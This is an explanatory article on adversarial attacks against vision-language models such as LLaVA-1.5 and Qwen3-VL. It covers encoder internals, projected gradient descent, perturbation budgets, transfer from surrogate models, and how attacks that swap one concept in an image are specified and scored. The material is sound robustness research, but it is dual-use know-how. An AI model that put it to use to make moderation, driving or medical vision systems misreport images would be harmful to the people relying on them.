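# Adversarial attacks on vision-language models: why control over single concepts in an image is hard to achieve

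## How a vision-language model reads an image and what a perturbation changes

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text, usually a question or an instruction, and answers in text. Chat assistants that accept photographs are VLMs. Content moderation, driver assistance and medical image interpretation also increasingly rely on them, as Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) note in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*. An adversarial attack on a VLM is a deliberate change to an image's pixels, usually too small for a person to notice, that makes the model misreport what the image shows.

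Researchers first studied such attacks on classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, and the only goal was to cause a wrong label. A VLM isn't limited to a fixed list, so an attacker may want it to report a dog as a cat but still describe the lawn, the fence and the red ball correctly. Changing one concept without affecting the rest is harder than causing a wrong answer, in large part because of how the model turns pixels into words. The main example below is LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, because it has few parts and they are well documented.

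### From pixels to patch vectors

A user gives a vision-language model a photograph of a dog on a lawn, 336 pixels on each side, and asks "What animal is this?" The image first goes to an image encoder, here a vision transformer, a design introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy et al., 2020). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches of P × P pixels, so an image of height H and width W gives N = HW/P² patches. With P = 14, the dog photograph becomes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, and one learned matrix turns these into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder then adds a position vector to each patch vector, because the patch vectors alone don't indicate where in the image the patches were.

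The encoder adds one more vector, the class token or [CLS], to the front of the sequence. It belongs to no part of the image and starts out identical for every image, but its final state serves as a summary of the whole picture. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) explains that this works because the error signal in training comes only from the class token's output, while the patches are the only input that varies, so the network has to move information from the patches into the class token. Some encoders do without it. The SigLIP encoder inside *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a small VLM for cybersecurity images, outputs a 27 × 27 grid of patch vectors and no summary vector.

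The 577 vectors now pass through a stack of layers (24 layers in the "Large" size that LLaVA-1.5 uses). In each layer, self-attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector at each position instead of overwriting it.

### Self-attention, and the difference between a value feature and a patch feature

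Inside an attention step, three learned matrices turn the vector z at each position into three shorter ones, a query q, a key k and a value v. The output at position i is a weighted sum of the values at all positions:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here D_h is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Queries and keys only set the weights, while values carry the content from one position to another.

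A toy case with three patches shows what happens to that content. Patch 1 covers the dog's fur and has the value (1, 0). Patches 2 and 3 cover grass, and both have the value (0, 1). Suppose the scaled scores of patch 1's query against the three keys are 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. Their exponentials are about 5, 3 and 2, so the weights come to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the output at patch 1 is

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (0.5, 0.5).

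Before the sum, the vector at patch 1 was all fur. After it, half is grass.

Real attention layers run several such computations in parallel, called heads. A Large vision transformer has 16 heads per layer, each with values 64 numbers long, and a further matrix combines their results. *V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) joins a patch's 16 value vectors end to end into one vector, the patch's value feature. This is what the patch contributes inside an attention layer before contributions from different patches mix. A patch feature is the vector at the same position in the encoder's final output, after the weighted sum, the additions and the feed-forward step.

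A value feature can contain information from outside its own square of the image. The last layer computes its values from vectors that have already gone through 23 rounds of mixing, and in a standard vision transformer every position can draw on every other in each round. The value feature skips only the last round. Experiments on the encoder are needed to determine whether this is enough to avoid entanglement, the mixing of several objects or the whole scene in one feature, because the answer doesn't follow from the formula.

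### CLIP and its shared space for images and text

The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text. Each ends in a linear projection into the same space, so that an image and a sentence both become vectors of equal length and one can compare them directly. The measure of comparison is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

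$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors. Suppose the model maps the dog photograph to a = (2, 1, 2), the text "a photo of a dog" to b = (1, 2, 2), and "a photo of a teapot" to c = (2, −2, 1). All three vectors have length 3, so the cosine of any two is their dot product divided by 9. The dot product of a and b is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, which gives a cosine of 8/9, or about 0.89. The dot product of a and c is 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, which gives 4/9, or about 0.44. Doubling every entry of a would not change either cosine.

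Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Training raised the cosine similarity of the true pairs in each batch and lowered that of the mismatched pairs, of which there were more than a billion per batch.

Cosines in the trained model are much lower than in the toy example, and even a good match scores well below 1. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a CLIP ViT-B/32 model to compare unaltered images with randomly chosen sentences. The cosine averaged 0.142 for unrelated photographs and 0.313 for images that a text-to-image generator had made from the sentence itself. Small differences matter because, in training, CLIP multiplies cosines by a learned factor, capped at 100, before it applies a softmax. At that cap, a difference of 0.171 makes the matching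 sentence more than twenty million times as probable as the other.

CLIP's training objective compares a whole image with a whole caption. Its vision transformers use the class token's output to represent the image in that comparison, so training does not directly require the feature at a patch showing a dog to represent the dog. LLaVA-1.5, however, discards the class token's output and uses the patch features.

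### The connector and the language model

A language model processes one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). The image encoder's vectors do not fit that format, so a connector converts them. In the original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the connector was a single matrix, H = W·Z, where Z holds the patch vectors and H the resulting visual tokens. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and raised the image resolution to 336 pixels. *OnceSelect* (2026), a study of training data that reuses LLaVA-1.5, reports that the connector converts vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of 4,096.

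It also reports that the vectors come from the second-to-last encoder layer, so LLaVA-1.5 receives the input to CLIP's last layer. LLaVA-1.5 does not use the last layer's value features, which are this input after a normalisation and one matrix multiplication, or the final patch features, which are the same input after one more round of mixing. An attack that alters either of these in CLIP affects LLaVA-1.5 only to the extent that it also alters the last layer's input.

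The 576 visual tokens then stand in one sequence with the tokens of the question. Attention in the language model is causal, meaning that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, whereas in the encoder it runs in both directions. From the last position the model computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the sequence, and repeats. The probability of a full answer is therefore a product,

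$$p(\text{answer}) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and each word depends on the words already there as well as on the image. If a changed pixel pattern tips an early word from "dog" to "cat", the rest of the sentence continues from "cat".

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out that the visual tokens the connector produces don't correspond to meaningful words when one looks up their nearest vocabulary entries. They also tested where LLaVA-1.5 keeps the information about an object. In photographs with one small object, covering about 2 to 4% of the area, they replaced chosen visual tokens with an average token and asked the model for a description. Replacing the tokens at the object's location, 12.6 on average, removed the object from 33% of the descriptions that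 had named it. Replacing the immediate neighbours as well, for an average of 33.4 tokens in total, raised this to 72%. Replacing the few tokens with unusually large norm, which other work links to global image content, removed the object from 5%.

So the information about an object is mostly in the patches it covers, with a good deal in adjacent patches. Neo and colleagues kept only images in which the model failed to name the object once noise covered it. This excludes scenes where the model can infer the object from its surroundings, such as a mouse from a keyboard. In ordinary photographs, the model probably relies more on context.

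Newer VLMs mostly keep the same three parts but differ in the details. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a SigLIP-2 encoder, a connector that merges each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into one visual token, and a language model. Qwen3-VL also uses DeepStack, which takes vectors from three levels of the encoder, converts them separately and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. An attack objective that covers only the encoder's final output does not constrain these added vectors. According to the comparison of architectures in *Counting Circuits* (2026), the predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, limits much of its encoder's attention to local windows, so patches there mix information over shorter distances.

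A few models drop the encoder. Most sizes of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 have a vision transformer, but in the 12-billion-parameter version one matrix projects raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels straight into the language model (Gemma Team, 2026, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*). *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang et al., 2026) reports that most models still use a pretrained encoder. In its controlled comparison, encoder-free models did worse on questions about images than models with an encoder at equal training compute. But an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did as well as a pretrained one, and Kimi K3 already uses an encoder trained from scratch in this way. If more developers do the same, fewer VLMs will contain an encoder closely related to a public one such as CLIP.

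### The perturbation and its budget

A perturbation δ is the change that an attacker adds to the pixel values of an image x, giving x + δ. The usual limit on δ is an ℓ∞ budget, ε. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute value among its entries, so the condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that any number of pixel values can change, but none by more than ε. Papers scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and write ε as a fraction with denominator 255, because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

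If a pixel's red value is 120, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can set it anywhere from 116 to 124, a shift of at most 1.6% of the full range. With a budget of 16/255, the limits are 104 and 136, or 6.3% either way. The green and blue values can change by the same amounts. Values near the ends of the scale have less room. Under the larger budget, 250 can fall to 234 but rise only to 255.

Each shift is small, but the attacker chooses one separately for each of the 338,688 colour values in a 336 × 336 image. In a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights all have magnitude w, random changes of ±ε mostly cancel and shift the total by roughly εw√n. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, the total shifts by εwn, which is √n times as much. That is a factor of 24 for the 588 values in one patch and 582 for the whole image. Deep networks are not simple sums, but over small distances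 they behave enough like them that the effect of random noise at 4/255 is a poor guide to what a chosen perturbation at 4/255 can do.

The ℓ∞ budget is an imperfect proxy for whether two images look the same to a person. A shift of 16 levels can go unnoticed in foliage but be plainly visible in a clear sky. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) did much to make this budget standard, but left better notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

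### Projected gradient descent

To find signs that work together, an attacker needs a score J that rises as the model's behaviour approaches the goal. J might be the probability of a chosen answer, or the cosine between the attacked image's features and those of some target. The gradient of J with respect to the image gives, for every colour value, the direction and rate at which J changes when that value changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one update:

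$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t))\big)$$

Every value moves by the same step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The projection Π then clips any value that has left the budget or the valid range. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, writes the clipping out for a single value x′ with original x, in units of 0 to 255, as min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}. (With J as a score to raise, the update is strictly an ascent. The name comes from the equivalent task of lowering a loss.)

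Here is one step on four colour values, partway through an attack with ε = 4 and α = 2, both in pixel levels:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 200 | 254 | 60 |
| Value before the step | 123 | 198 | 255 | 60 |
| Gradient of J | +0.80 | −0.03 | +0.20 | −0.50 |
| After moving by 2 | 125 | 196 | 257 | 58 |
| Allowed range | 116–124 | 196–204 | 250–255 | 56–64 |
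| After clipping | 124 | 196 | 255 | 58 |

The first value stops at the limit set by the budget, and the third stops at the end of the scale. The second moves as far as the fourth despite its much smaller gradient, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. This suits an ℓ∞ budget, which lets each value change by any amount up to the same limit.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced this loop for classifiers. It used a step size of one level and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for a budget of 4 and 20 for a budget of 16. Attackers can also build the limit into the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues write δ as ε · tanh(u) and optimise u freely, since tanh always stays between −1 and 1.

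The attack changes pixels anywhere in the image in whatever way raises J. The update has no term for dogs, cats or lawns, so attackers can restrict the change to a single concept only by how they define J.

### What the attacker can inspect

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, because each pixel's effect has to be traced through the network. Which scores J an attacker can use therefore depends on how much of the model they have.

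With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and weights of the entire VLM and can define J on the answer, the visual tokens or anything in between. Encoder-only access covers the image encoder but not the language model, so the attacker has to define J on image features and hope that changing them changes the answer as intended. Encoder-only access is common when a VLM uses open components. Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's weights frozen throughout LLaVA's training, so anyone who downloads that CLIP model has LLaVA's exact encoder. The Qwen Team continued to train SigLIP-2, so the public version is related but not identical to the encoder in Qwen3-VL. Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder to obtain.

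An attacker with black-box access can submit images and questions and see the model's text answers, as with a commercial service. The attacker can estimate the gradient by trying many small random changes to the image, comparing the answers with the desired one, and combining the changes in proportion to how much each helped. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, an open model whose gradients are available, and then submit the resulting image to the target model. If the attack also works there, it is said to transfer. Zhao and colleagues note that the chance of transfer depends heavily on how similar the two models are.

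What a reported budget means also depends on the attacker's access to the model. Zhang and colleagues optimise directly on the model they test, and they state that their ε includes no allowance for transfer to other models, or for compression and rescaling of the image before it reaches the model. A white-box budget of 4/255 and a black-box budget of 16/255 measure different things, so the difference between them cannot by itself show that one model is more robust than the other.

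## Stating the goal: a wrong label versus a changed concept

Projected gradient descent raises whatever score an attacker specifies, so the score has to express the attacker's goal. Such a score is easy to write for a classifier but hard to write for a VLM, and the goals are often quite different across papers that report control over what an image means.

The example for every kind of model below is a photograph of a dog sitting on a sofa beside its owner, a woman. The attacker wants the model to report a cat on the sofa beside the woman.

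### One label from a fixed list

The standard statement of a targeted attack on a classifier comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A classifier computes a probability for each label on its list, and its output C(x) is the most probable one. The attacker picks a target label t other than the correct one and solves

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

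where D measures the distance between the two images. The condition C(x + δ) = t is either true or false and provides no gradient. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace it with a function f that reaches zero exactly when the label is t. They compared seven candidates, and the most effective was

$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\big)$$

Here Z holds the logits, the raw scores before the softmax. Suppose a classifier with four labels gives the photograph the logits dog 9, sofa 7, person 6 and cat 5. With "cat" as the target, f is 9 − 5 = 4. If a perturbation raises cat to 7.5, lowers dog to 6.8 and leaves the other two unchanged, f is 0 and the label becomes "cat".

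Anyone who has the model and the image can repeat this check. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on thirteen models and defences using the same 1,000 images, each with a correct label and a prescribed target label. For untargeted attacks, the success rate is the share of attacked images whose label differs from the correct one. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who accepts any wrong label needs no perturbation for the other 20%. The same applies to VLMs, so a tester should first discard the images that the model already misreads.

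The check is simple partly because it tests only the label. If the perturbation also drops the sofa logit from 7 to 1 and the person logit from 6 to −3, the label is still "cat" and the attack still counts as a complete success. A classifier outputs one label, so replacing "dog" with "cat" both injects the target and removes the source, and the output contains nothing else to preserve. Nie and colleagues rightly credit attacks on task-specific models with a high degree of control, but for a classifier that control covers only a single label.

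Even with a goal this clear, the choice of loss strongly affects how often an attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner also tried the function above with probabilities in place of logits. Both versions reach zero for the same images. On handwritten digits with a random target label, the logit version succeeded every time and the probability version 44% of the time (with one of their three ways of keeping pixel values in range). For the hardest target label, the figures were 100% and 18%. Softmax probabilities barely change near a confidently classified image, so the attack has almost no gradient to follow.

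Defensive distillation, a way of training networks to resist attacks, had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it on every image. A low success rate can result from a poor choice of the attack's loss function as easily as from a robust model, including when the attack targets a single concept in a VLM.

Mądry and colleagues turned the problem around. They fix a set S of allowed perturbations and look for the one that does the most harm:

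$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

An untargeted attack changes the image to raise L, the loss of a network with parameters θ on the correct label y. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss on a label t that the attacker chooses. To test whether the search gets stuck, researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. Such a result gives an evaluator some grounds to attribute a failed attack to the network's strength rather than to bad luck in the search, provided L is the right thing to maximise. In classification, L and y come with the dataset, so researchers could concentrate on S, the set of allowed changes to the image. A VLM evaluation can reuse S unchanged, but it lacks a ready-made L and y.

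### A label for every pixel

Precise local control existed before VLMs, in semantic segmentation. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, so its output for the photograph is a map with a dog region, a sofa region and a person region. The attacker can state the whole goal as a change to this map, in which the dog region is relabeled "cat" and every other pixel keeps its class.

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, did something close to this with street scenes. They wanted a network to stop seeing pedestrians and to see everything else as before. An attacker doesn't have the true labels, so they took the network's own prediction on the clean image as the baseline. Pixels outside the pedestrian regions had to keep their predicted class. Each pedestrian pixel had to take the class of the nearest pixel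 outside those regions, so that road or pavement filled the gap. The loss has a weight ω between the two demands:

$$J^{\omega} = \frac{1}{|I|}\Big[\,\omega \sum_{\text{pedestrian pixels}} J_{\text{cls}} \;+\; (1-\omega) \sum_{\text{other pixels}} J_{\text{cls}}\Big]$$

J_cls is the ordinary classification loss at one pixel, measured against the desired class, and |I| is the number of pixels. The first sum covers source removal and the second covers preservation. Metzen and colleagues computed one universal perturbation, a single pattern for every image, with a budget of 10/255. On images that had played no part in computing it, the results were:

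| Weight ω on pedestrian pixels | No weighting | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian pixels hidden | 41% | 70% | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Other pixels preserved | 96% | 94% | 91% | 89% | 86% |

Pedestrians fill so little of a street scene that, without weighting, the background accounts for nearly all of the loss, and the attack mostly fails to remove them. Removing them requires an extreme weight, which means somewhat less of the background is preserved. The images have 1,024 × 512 pixels, so even when 86% of the background is preserved, around 70,000 pixels have the wrong class. Metzen and colleagues concede that a person who looked closely at the segmentation map would probably become suspicious.

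Using the same pattern for every image severely limits the attack, though. With the same budget, a separate perturbation computed for each image came close to perfect on both measures. A single small perturbation thus controlled more than half a million outputs, each with a prescribed value.

Metzen and colleagues also faced a difficulty that doesn't arise when attacking a classifier with one output. The gradients for two pixels can point in opposite directions, and pixels that already have the desired class still influence the perturbation, because the loss keeps rewarding greater confidence. They therefore set a pixel's loss to zero once the network gave it the desired class with more than 75% confidence, so that the gradient came only from the remaining pixels.

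Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, gave every pixel n a wrong label l′ alongside its correct label l, and minimised

$$\sum_n \big[f_{l_n}(x, n) - f_{l'_n}(x, n)\big]$$

where f is the network's score for a label at that pixel. One term pushes the old class down and the other pushes the new class up, so this loss treats source removal and target injection separately. A couple of pictures show predicted regions in arrangements that the attackers chose. The measurements, however, are of damage: on one network, mean intersection-over-union (an overlap score, 100% when the map is perfect) fell from 65.5% to 4.1%. A drop like that shows that the map is wrong, and says little about whether it is wrong in the intended way. For precise control, the per-image result of Metzen and colleagues is much better evidence.

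Xie and colleagues also attacked object detectors, which first propose a set of boxes and then classify what is in each. The list of outputs isn't fixed, because a perturbed image can lead the detector to propose new boxes that the attack never covered, and the detector may classify those correctly. They found that covering about 3,000 boxes per image instead of 300 worked well, since almost any box the detector might propose then lay within a few pixels of one already covered. An attacker targeting a VLM faces a similar difficulty, because they have to choose a sample of users' possible questions in advance.

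### Captions: many right outputs

Captioning networks of the same period joined an image encoder to a recurrent network that wrote one sentence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, made such a network write a caption of their choice. As targets for 1,000 photographs they used captions that the network had produced for other, randomly chosen photographs, and they succeeded 95.8% of the time. Their loss applies Carlini and Wagner's comparison at each word position t of the target caption S:

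$$\sum_t \max\big(-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\big)$$

Here z contains the logits over the vocabulary, and κ is the margin by which the desired word's logit should exceed the others. If S is "a cat sitting on a sofa next to a woman", this loss covers injection, removal and preservation together, but only for that sentence.

Chen and colleagues themselves say that an exact sentence is a poor way to state the goal, because captions with the same meaning can use different words and shouldn't count as different classes. If every caption were a class, there could also be more classes than training images. So they also tried targeting keywords. For each keyword, the loss uses the position where that word is closest to having the highest score, and the network generates the rest of the caption. These attacks succeeded even more often than those targeting an exact sentence.

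Targeting keywords created a new problem, called keyword collision. If the keywords are "cat" and "woman", both can be leading candidates for the second word, as in "A cat ..." and "A woman ...". The loss is then close to zero, even though only one of them can take that position. The fix was to close a position to the other keywords once one keyword had taken it. The loss still has no term that penalizes "dog" or measures whether the remaining words are true, so "A cat and a dog on a bed with a woman" would satisfy it.

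Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, fixed words at chosen positions and left the others free. For the photograph, the target could be "a cat _ _ a sofa _ _ a woman". The probability of such a partial caption is a sum over every way of filling the gaps:

$$P(\text{fixed words}) = \sum_{\text{fillings}} P(\text{fixed words}, \text{filling})$$

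With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10¹⁶ ways to fill four gaps. Xu and colleagues kept only the three most probable words for each gap, which leaves 81 combinations.

The goal is now a set of acceptable outputs whose probabilities the attacker adds up, which is the right form for a VLM too. But membership in this set depends on word positions rather than meaning, so "A woman and her cat share a couch" falls outside it even though it describes the intended scene. A captioning network of this kind also writes only one description, whereas a VLM's user can follow any description with a question.

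### What control over a concept requires

For the VLM to have taken the dog for a cat, and changed its mind about nothing else, its answers must meet four requirements.

Target injection requires that the model reports a cat, and source removal requires that it no longer reports a dog. In practice, an attack can achieve one without the other. Zhang and colleagues adapted an existing attack, PA-Attack, to push an image towards a target through one global objective. At a budget of 16/255, Qwen3-VL's answers denied that the source was present in 31% of cases but named the target as the main object in only about 0.5%. Their own attack had the opposite problem at small budgets, where it often added the target without fully replacing the source. At 2/255, the model's answers confirmed the target in 35.0% of cases, but in only 8.7% did they also name the target as the main object and deny the source.

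Preservation requires the model to still report the rest of the image, such as the sofa, the woman, her clothes and the lamp behind her. Attacks on classifiers have no equivalent requirement, but in segmentation, the second sum in Metzen and colleagues' loss expresses it. Nie and colleagues define the local semantic attack as one that alters a single concept. However, their formal statement of the goal only requires that answers to questions about the source concept fit the target concept instead, and sets no condition on answers about other concepts, such as the woman.

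The last requirement is consistency, meaning that the outcome must be the same for every reasonable question. If the model answers "cat" to "What animal is this?" but "a golden retriever" to "What breed is her pet?", the attacker has changed one answer, but the model still recognizes a dog in the image. Questions that presuppose a dog, such as "Why is the dog asleep?", have to be excluded because a model may accept the premise even when the image shows a real cat.

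### The goal as a formula

None of the papers above writes down all four requirements together, but their pieces are enough to do so. Let Q be a distribution over questions q. For each question let A_q be the set of acceptable answers, meaning those that would be true if a cat sat in the dog's place and the rest of the scene stayed as it is. The attacker wants a perturbation within the budget that makes the following expected loss small:

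$$R(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\Big[\,1 - \sum_{a \in A_q} p(a \mid x+\delta,\, q)\Big], \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The inner sum is the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, in any wording. R is 0 if the model always gives one and 1 if it never does.

Five questions, each with the same weight, show how this behaves. The last three columns are three ways an attack can fail:

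| Question | Acceptable answers | Nothing changed | Cat added, dog kept | Scene replaced by a cat alone on a bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What animal is in the picture? | cat, tabby, kitten | wrong | wrong | right |
| Is there a cat? | yes | wrong | right | right |
| Is there a dog? | no | wrong | wrong | right |
| What is the animal sitting on? | sofa, couch | right | right | wrong |
| Who is next to it? | a woman, its owner | right | right | wrong |
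| **R** | | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An attack that does nothing already gets two of the five questions right. With fifty questions about the room and three about the animal, it would get 94% right. The unweighted loss of Metzen and colleagues had the same problem. It hid only 41% of the pedestrian pixels because the background pixels dominated the loss. The table's last two columns have the same R, although one attack failed at removal and the other at preservation.

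A usable statement of the goal therefore groups the questions into injection, removal and preservation, and gives a separate R for each. An attacker who needs one number to optimise can take a weighted sum of the three, as ω does for pixels. Consistency needs a stricter measure than an average, because a model can average 95% right over twenty questions and still always wrongly answer "yes" to "Is there a dog?". A tester can also report the worst result over all questions, or count an image as a success only if every answer is acceptable.

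We also need a way to choose the sets A_q, because "report the dog as a cat" doesn't settle the colour of the cat or whether it wears the dog's collar. One solution is to edit the photograph so that it really shows a cat on the sofa, ask the unattacked model the questions, and use its answers as the reference. Metzen and colleagues did the equivalent when they used the network's own prediction on the clean image as their baseline. With this method, questions that the model gets wrong regardless of the image don't count as failures of the attack.

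### Why no single loss captures it

R is a sound definition of success but a poor objective for projected gradient descent, because its inner sum runs over every acceptable wording. Xu and colleagues could reduce their sum to a few dozen terms because most of the sentence was fixed. A VLM may answer "What animal is in the picture?" with "A cat.", "That's a tabby", "Her cat, curled up against a cushion", or three paragraphs, and no template can generate every acceptable answer. A second language model can judge whether a finished answer belongs to A_q, but its judgment provides no direct gradient with respect to the pixels.

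In practice, attackers choose one question and one wording of the answer, then raise the probability of that wording. When Zhang and colleagues implement such an attack as a baseline, the question asks for the main object and the target text is just the category label, such as "cat". They point out that this loss needs one particular prompt, whereas judging what the model sees takes several. The loss covers only one term of the inner sum in R, for one question. It has no term for the sofa, and it affects "Is there a dog?" only if the two answers happen to depend on the same features.

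An attacker can avoid the wording problem by defining the score on the model's internal vectors instead of its text, but must then know which vectors represent the dog. In a segmentation network, each pixel's class has its own entry in the output, so the loss can be computed on it directly. A VLM has no entry for "the animal on the sofa". Neo and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5, much of the information about an object is in adjacent patches, so a score on the patches that cover the dog misses some of it. A score on a summary of the whole image also includes the woman and the sofa.

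### How much of the gap is missing specification

Nie and colleagues blame poor control over VLMs partly on missing task boundaries, but class labels aren't clear either. ImageNet, the usual test set, has 1,000 labels, including more than a hundred dog breeds, several kinds of cat and a studio couch. It allows only one label per picture, so the photograph of the dog on the sofa has at least two defensible labels. Changing the label from one retriever breed to another counts as a successful untargeted attack, while a targeted attack that aims at "tabby" and gets "Egyptian cat" counts as a failure. The check is repeatable because researchers agreed to accept the list despite its oddities.

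VLM evaluations have also begun to settle such matters by convention. When Zhang and colleagues judge whether a model names the target, they accept synonyms and spelling variants but not broader or narrower terms, so if the target is "cat", neither "animal" nor "tabby" counts. Nie and colleagues had GPT-4o pick each target from the same broad category as the source but required the two to look clearly different, so the target for a Persian cat can be a dog but not a Siamese cat.

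These rules matter because nested concepts can make the goal contradictory. If the source is "dog" and the target is "puppy", source removal requires the model to answer "no" to "Is there a dog?", but target injection requires it to indicate that there is a puppy, which implies "yes". Zhang and colleagues discard labels that are too generic, which prevents some of these cases. They also sort their 469 image pairs by how close the source and target words are in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree of categories.

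So a good part of the gap is missing specification, which testers can supply by writing down, for example, fifty questions about the photograph, a list of acceptable answers for each, and a rule for synonyms. The attack then has to control fifty outputs with known desired values, far fewer than the half a million that Metzen and colleagues controlled almost perfectly. This comparison makes the VLM attack look somewhat easier than it is, because their network had a separate output for each place in the image, while all fifty answers pass through one language model and draw on the same visual tokens. Still, the segmentation result makes it hard to argue that a small perturbation lacks the capacity to change one thing and keep many others.

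Listing questions in advance doesn't help with the ones left off the list. A classifier's list of labels is complete, so an attack that works on that list has fully succeeded. Fifty questions are only a sample, and an attacker who optimises on them can succeed on all fifty and fail on the next one. This part of the gap lies in the task itself. Testers can measure it by withholding some questions from the attacker. Attackers can try what worked for Xie and colleagues with boxes, and cover so many questions that any new one is close to an old one. But boxes a few pixels apart show nearly the same part of the image, whereas "Is there a cat?" and "Is there a dog?" differ by one word and require opposite answers.

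## Scoring: what counts as a successful change

Papers on attacks against VLMs mostly use one of six scoring rules, none of which covers injection, removal, preservation and consistency together. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of attack. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) scored the same attacked images under two rules. Its attack, M-Attack, succeeded against GPT-4o 95% of the time under one rule and 13% under the other.

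The rules are easier to compare when applied to four possible descriptions of the attacked photograph. As before, the photograph shows a dog on a sofa beside a woman, and the attacker wants the model to describe a cat in the dog's place. Some rules need a target image, so suppose the attacker uses a photograph of a cat asleep on a car in the snow.

| Name | The model's description | What went wrong |
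|---|---|---|
| Swap | A cat sits on a sofa next to a woman. | nothing |
| Both animals | A cat and a dog sit on a sofa next to a woman. | removal |
| New scene | A cat sleeps on a snow-covered car. | preservation |
| Toy | A stuffed toy sits on a sofa next to a woman. | injection |

### Rules that compare the answer with a whole target

Zhao and colleagues picked a random caption as the target text and measured how close the VLM's answer came to it. They encoded both sentences with CLIP's text encoder, took the cosine, and averaged over the text encoders g₁ to g₅ of five CLIP models:

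$$s = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\cos\big(g_m(\text{answer}),\; g_m(\text{target text})\big)$$

The score measures how similar the model's answer is to the target text, and no particular value marks a success. Two English sentences about everyday scenes have a fairly high cosine similarity even when they describe different things. Answers about unaltered photographs had nothing to do with the target text, yet their similarity to it averaged 0.388 for LLaVA and 0.450 for BLIP, an older captioning model.

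M-Attack's attack success rate (ASR) is based on how similarly the attacked model describes the perturbed image and a target image. A judge (a language model that scores answers) rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating above 0.3 counts as a success. In the judge's instructions, ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 are for descriptions with the "same general theme", and a shared subject is required only from 0.5 upwards. The judge is also instructed to ignore fine detail, and to keep the rating high if one description has extra information that doesn't contradict the other.

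The threshold of 0.3 is lenient. On a larger set of 1,000 images, Li and colleagues report a success rate on GPT-4o of 86.8% at 0.3, 61.4% at both 0.4 and 0.5, and 5.6% at 0.9. So 29% of the successes at the usual threshold were rated between 0.3 and 0.4, where the two descriptions share a theme at most. The threshold also affects comparisons between attacks. M-Attack succeeds about twice as often as AnyAttack, which uses a trained network to generate perturbations, at 0.3 and more than seven times as often at 0.5.

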